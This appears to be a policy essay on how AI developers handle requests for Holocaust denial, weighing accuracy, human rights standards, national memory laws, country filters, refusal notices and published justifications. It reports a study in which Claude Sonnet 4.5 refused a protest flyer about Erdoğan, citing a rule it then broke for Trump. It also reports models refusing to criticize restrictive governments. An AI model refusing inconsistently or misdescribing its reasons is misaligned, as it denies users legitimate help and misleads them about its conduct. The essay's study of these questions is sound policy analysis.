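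FIRE, an American free-speech group, describes an approach called "user empowerment", which treats generative AI as a neutral tool and attributes harm to how people use it. For Holocaust denial, this would mean letting the model write a denial post and leaving the law to deal with anyone who misuses it. That would partly work in France, where publishing the post is a crime. In the United States there would usually be nothing to prosecute, so the approach amounts to accepting the post and relying on other people to refute it. Many Americans would defend that result, but a developer that accepts it is making a choice about denial and cannot call that choice neutral.

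### What accuracy settles

Accuracy is the best standard for what a model asserts in its own voice. It works in every country, does not require guessing the user's motives, and protects the history of other genocides equally. A model that follows it tells students in both Paris and Istanbul that the Armenian genocide happened, as historians have documented.

Paragraph 49 of General Comment 34 was meant to prevent the imposition of an official history. A model that answers truthfully about the Holocaust does not impose one, even if hundreds of millions of people use it, because they can disagree without being punished. Its answers are more like an official day of remembrance, which citizens are free to ignore. The objection that the model imposes a history would have more force if a developer suspended users for arguing with it about Treblinka.

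An accuracy rule should cover only questions of fact. A model should say plainly that the gas chambers existed. Where historians still disagree, as they do about the date of the decision to murder all the Jews of Europe, it should describe the debate without taking a side.

Requested text is different because the user knows he is asking for advocacy. A debating coach may want a speech for a position she thinks is wrong, and a novelist may need a character who lies. Neither could use a model that wrote only accurate text. Most developers would also let a model write a tongue-in-cheek post claiming that the Earth is flat. A model that writes that post but refuses the Treblinka one is applying a standard other than accuracy, because both posts are false. The most likely difference is that the Treblinka post harms an identifiable group of people.

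Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, who draw a similar line, admit that human rights standards do not bind companies and that it is uncertain exactly how those standards apply to chatbots, whose conversations are often private and involve several exchanges. A draft that stays in a private chat has misled nobody, so the case for refusing to write it depends on what the user is likely to do with it.

In an earlier article, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt argued that human rights standards generally protect misinformation unless there is a strong reason to limit it, such as foreign interference in elections. They are right that falsity alone does not justify a restriction, but Jewish organisations also object that a text denying the gas chambers, whose existence Höss confirmed in court, accuses the survivors of lying. For that reason, the American Jewish Committee considers labels and education insufficient,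 and ADL rewards AI models for refusing to write denialist talking points.

This is a better reason than accuracy for refusing the persuasive post, but it is open to challenge. Kaye would still expect the company to show that its rule was necessary, and most denial posts would not meet The Future of Free Speech's test of direct incitement to violence. ADL's scores show only how well a model matches ADL's preferred answers, and nobody cited here has measured whether refusing private drafts reduces hostility to Jews.

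A developer can choose between several responses to a denial request:

- It can refuse and give no reason.
- It can refuse and explain the evidence.
- It can write about deniers' arguments in a form that includes the rebuttal.
- It can write the post and add a correction, which the user can delete in a second.

In this reference's judgement, a bare refusal is the worst of the four kinds of answer. De Baets reports the common objection that denial laws make the truth about genocide look too fragile for debate and let convicted deniers pose as martyrs for free speech. Deniers could use a screenshot of a chatbot declining to discuss Treblinka in the same way. If the model declines to write the post but explains the evidence from transport records and excavations, a denier has much less to show his followers, and a user who was only misinformed learns something. Researchers could test this judgement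 by comparing how people respond to each kind of answer.

### Denial laws and the memory laws of other countries

A developer might refuse the Treblinka post, whose claim the excavations refute, for the simpler reason that publishing it is a crime in France and Germany. A company that does business there has a sensible reason to be careful with users in those countries, but this doesn't justify a rule for everyone, because other countries also have laws about the past.

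| Country | Law | What a model that followed it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | A 2014 law punishes denial of facts that the Nuremberg tribunal established, and also false statements about Soviet conduct in the Second World War. | Avoid saying that the Soviet Union invaded Poland in 1939, which it did |
| Turkey | A 1951 law protects the memory of Atatürk. Prosecutors have also charged writers with insulting the nation for calling the killing of the Armenians genocide. | Avoid calling the documented destruction of the Armenians genocide |
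| Poland | In 2018 parliament made it a crime to blame the Polish nation for Nazi crimes contrary to the facts. It dropped the penalties within months but kept civil claims. | Play down the part of Polish residents in the murder of their Jewish neighbours at Jedwabne in 1941, which Polish state investigators confirmed |

The Russian example has a precedent. In 2016 a Russian court fined Vladimir Luzgin for sharing an article that said Germany and the Soviet Union had jointly attacked Poland in 1939. Both countries invaded Poland that September after secretly agreeing to divide it.

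De Baets describes the worry behind this comparison as the "ratchet effect". Opponents argue that a state that criminalises denial of one genocide has no logical reason to stop there, and the list of taboos keeps growing. A developer with a worldwide product would be exposed to every country's list. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* compared how six jurisdictions treat AI-generated speech. It ranked the United States as the most protective and China as the least, so a model that obeyed both could say only what China allowed.

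The fact that France is a democracy separates its law from Russia's but not from Poland's, since Poland is a democracy too. A developer could also say that the French law protects a true account, while Russian judges have punished a true statement. This distinction is sound, but it depends on accuracy, and the statute adds nothing to it. By the same test, the developer would also have to obey the part of the Russian law that punishes denial of the crimes that the Nuremberg tribunal established.

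Alternatively, a model could follow only the laws that comply with the Covenant. UN guidance is clear on some laws. According to De Baets, the UN's free-expression rapporteur and other international rapporteurs declared in 2014 that local tradition can never justify special protection for historical figures, which rules out the law on Atatürk. But a developer that applies the Covenant to Turkey must also apply it to France, and paragraph 49 casts serious doubt on any law that punishes denial alone. ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation based in London, opposes such laws because they "end up elevating history to dogma" and because laws against incitement already cover the dangerous cases.

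The best defence of the French and German laws is the European Court of Human Rights' argument that those countries' history justifies them. This is a strong reason to respect French law in France, but it doesn't support applying that law to a user in Chile.

The consistency argument works against a developer that refuses Holocaust denial because it is illegal, but not against one that refuses it because it attacks Jews. The second developer has no duty to enforce Russian or Turkish memory laws, because saying that the Soviet Union invaded Poland does not attack a protected group. It does have a duty to treat similar attacks on other groups the same way. If its model refuses to write a post accusing Jews of making up the gas chambers, a lie that Höss's testimony refutes, it should also refuse to write one accusing the Tutsi of making up the Rwandan genocide, which an international tribunal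 has proved. If a model refuses only the denial that French law bans, outsiders will reasonably suspect that the law is the real reason.

Irene Khan, who followed Kaye as UN Special Rapporteur, has given a practical reason to start from human rights law. According to Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, she says that companies whose rules are grounded in those standards are better able to resist governments that want them to remove legitimate speech. A company that has already given way to one government's account of history merely because it was law has weaker grounds for refusing another's.

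### Limits by country

Under Principle 23 of the UN Guiding Principles, a company facing conflicting requirements should look for ways to honour human rights principles, but it isn't expected to break the law. A developer can do this by complying with the law as narrowly as possible. The Oversight Board points to a method that social networks already use, blocking content only in the country whose law requires it.

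A developer could copy this by estimating a user's location from an account or internet address and adding a system instruction or filter for users in France. The rule would have to stay outside the model, because a refusal learned in training applies in every country. A filter for local users cannot explain why models in the Board's study were more likely to refuse to criticize governments with restrictive laws, even for a user in Australia.

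When a company builds a product on a model, the developer may see the location of the company's server but not of its users, so the company would have to apply any limit that depends on the user's country. Developers also cannot impose such a limit on someone who has downloaded a model and runs it at home.

Limits by country also work better for posts than for drafts. A social network can hide a post from readers in France wherever its author lives, but a model cannot predict who will read a draft. A user in Chicago could ask for a post in French denying the murders at Treblinka, then publish it to an audience in Lyon. A French historian who asks for a summary of denialist literature is not about to commit an offence. In France, the limit should therefore cover sincere denial that the user intends to publish, not teaching, drama or archival work.

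Country-specific limits are useful only if a model would otherwise write Holocaust denial, so they are irrelevant to a developer that considers denial hateful and has its model refuse to write it anywhere.

### Notices

The Oversight Board has proposed that developers tell users which country's law has shaped an answer. Meta set a precedent in 2024, when it began notifying users whose content it had removed at a government's request. A user in Lyon who learned that French law caused a refusal could complain to the company or his member of parliament, or ask a different question.

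A truthful notice is hard to produce because models' explanations for their refusals are unreliable. In the Oversight Board's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a protest flyer about President Erdoğan and said that its rule applied to any political figure, "regardless of country", but it wrote all five of the flyers requested about President Trump. The developer should therefore write the notice and attach it to the filter or instruction that blocked the request. If the refusal came from training, nobody may know whether a law influenced it, in which case an honest notice could not name one.

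German records and surviving ruins prove that the Holocaust happened, but deniers claim that laws against denial exist because the evidence is weak. A notice reading only "French law prevents this answer" would help them make that argument. The notice should state that the denial is false, link to the evidence, and then name the law.

Developers also have to inform the businesses that use their models. The Board recommends doing this in the standard documents that accompany a model, so that a museum building an educational tool can learn in advance whether the model will refuse to quote deniers. If it will, the museum could choose another model or ask for an exception.

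### Published reasons

Notices can make a bad rule visible, but only a published justification addresses whether the developer should have the rule at all. None of the eight companies that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues examined had stated a legitimate aim for restricting hate speech, so even a short justification would be progress.

For the denial post, this reference would expect one to cover the following:

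- **The aim.** The rule protects Jewish people's equality and their ability to take part in public life without facing claims that they invented their own murder, which the German records document.
- **The scope.** It applies to sincere, persuasive denial that a user is likely to publish. It does not apply to questions, teaching, fiction, research or translation for an archive.
- **Milder measures.** The developer explains why a correction or a discussion of the evidence would not be enough, and uses them where they would.
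- **Evidence.** It reports how often the model writes denial on request, and how often it wrongly refuses teachers and archivists.
- **Comparison.** It says how the model treats denial of other genocides.
- **Review.** It sets a date for deciding whether the rule is still necessary.

Gathering evidence would be the hardest part, as it was for Meta. A developer can count refusals fairly easily, but it cannot see what happens to a post after the user copies it. It might find that deniers write their own posts or use another model, which would weaken the case for refusing. Publishing the rule's scope would also help some users disguise their requests, for instance by calling a pamphlet a monologue. Developers already accept that risk when they publish rules about more dangerous subjects.

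A justification requires less effort than the other two remedies and works in every country, whichever standard the developer adopts. But a company can write a persuasive one and change nothing, so outsiders need to be able to compare its reasons with the model's answers. Meta's ban received such scrutiny only because the company had set up the Oversight Board.
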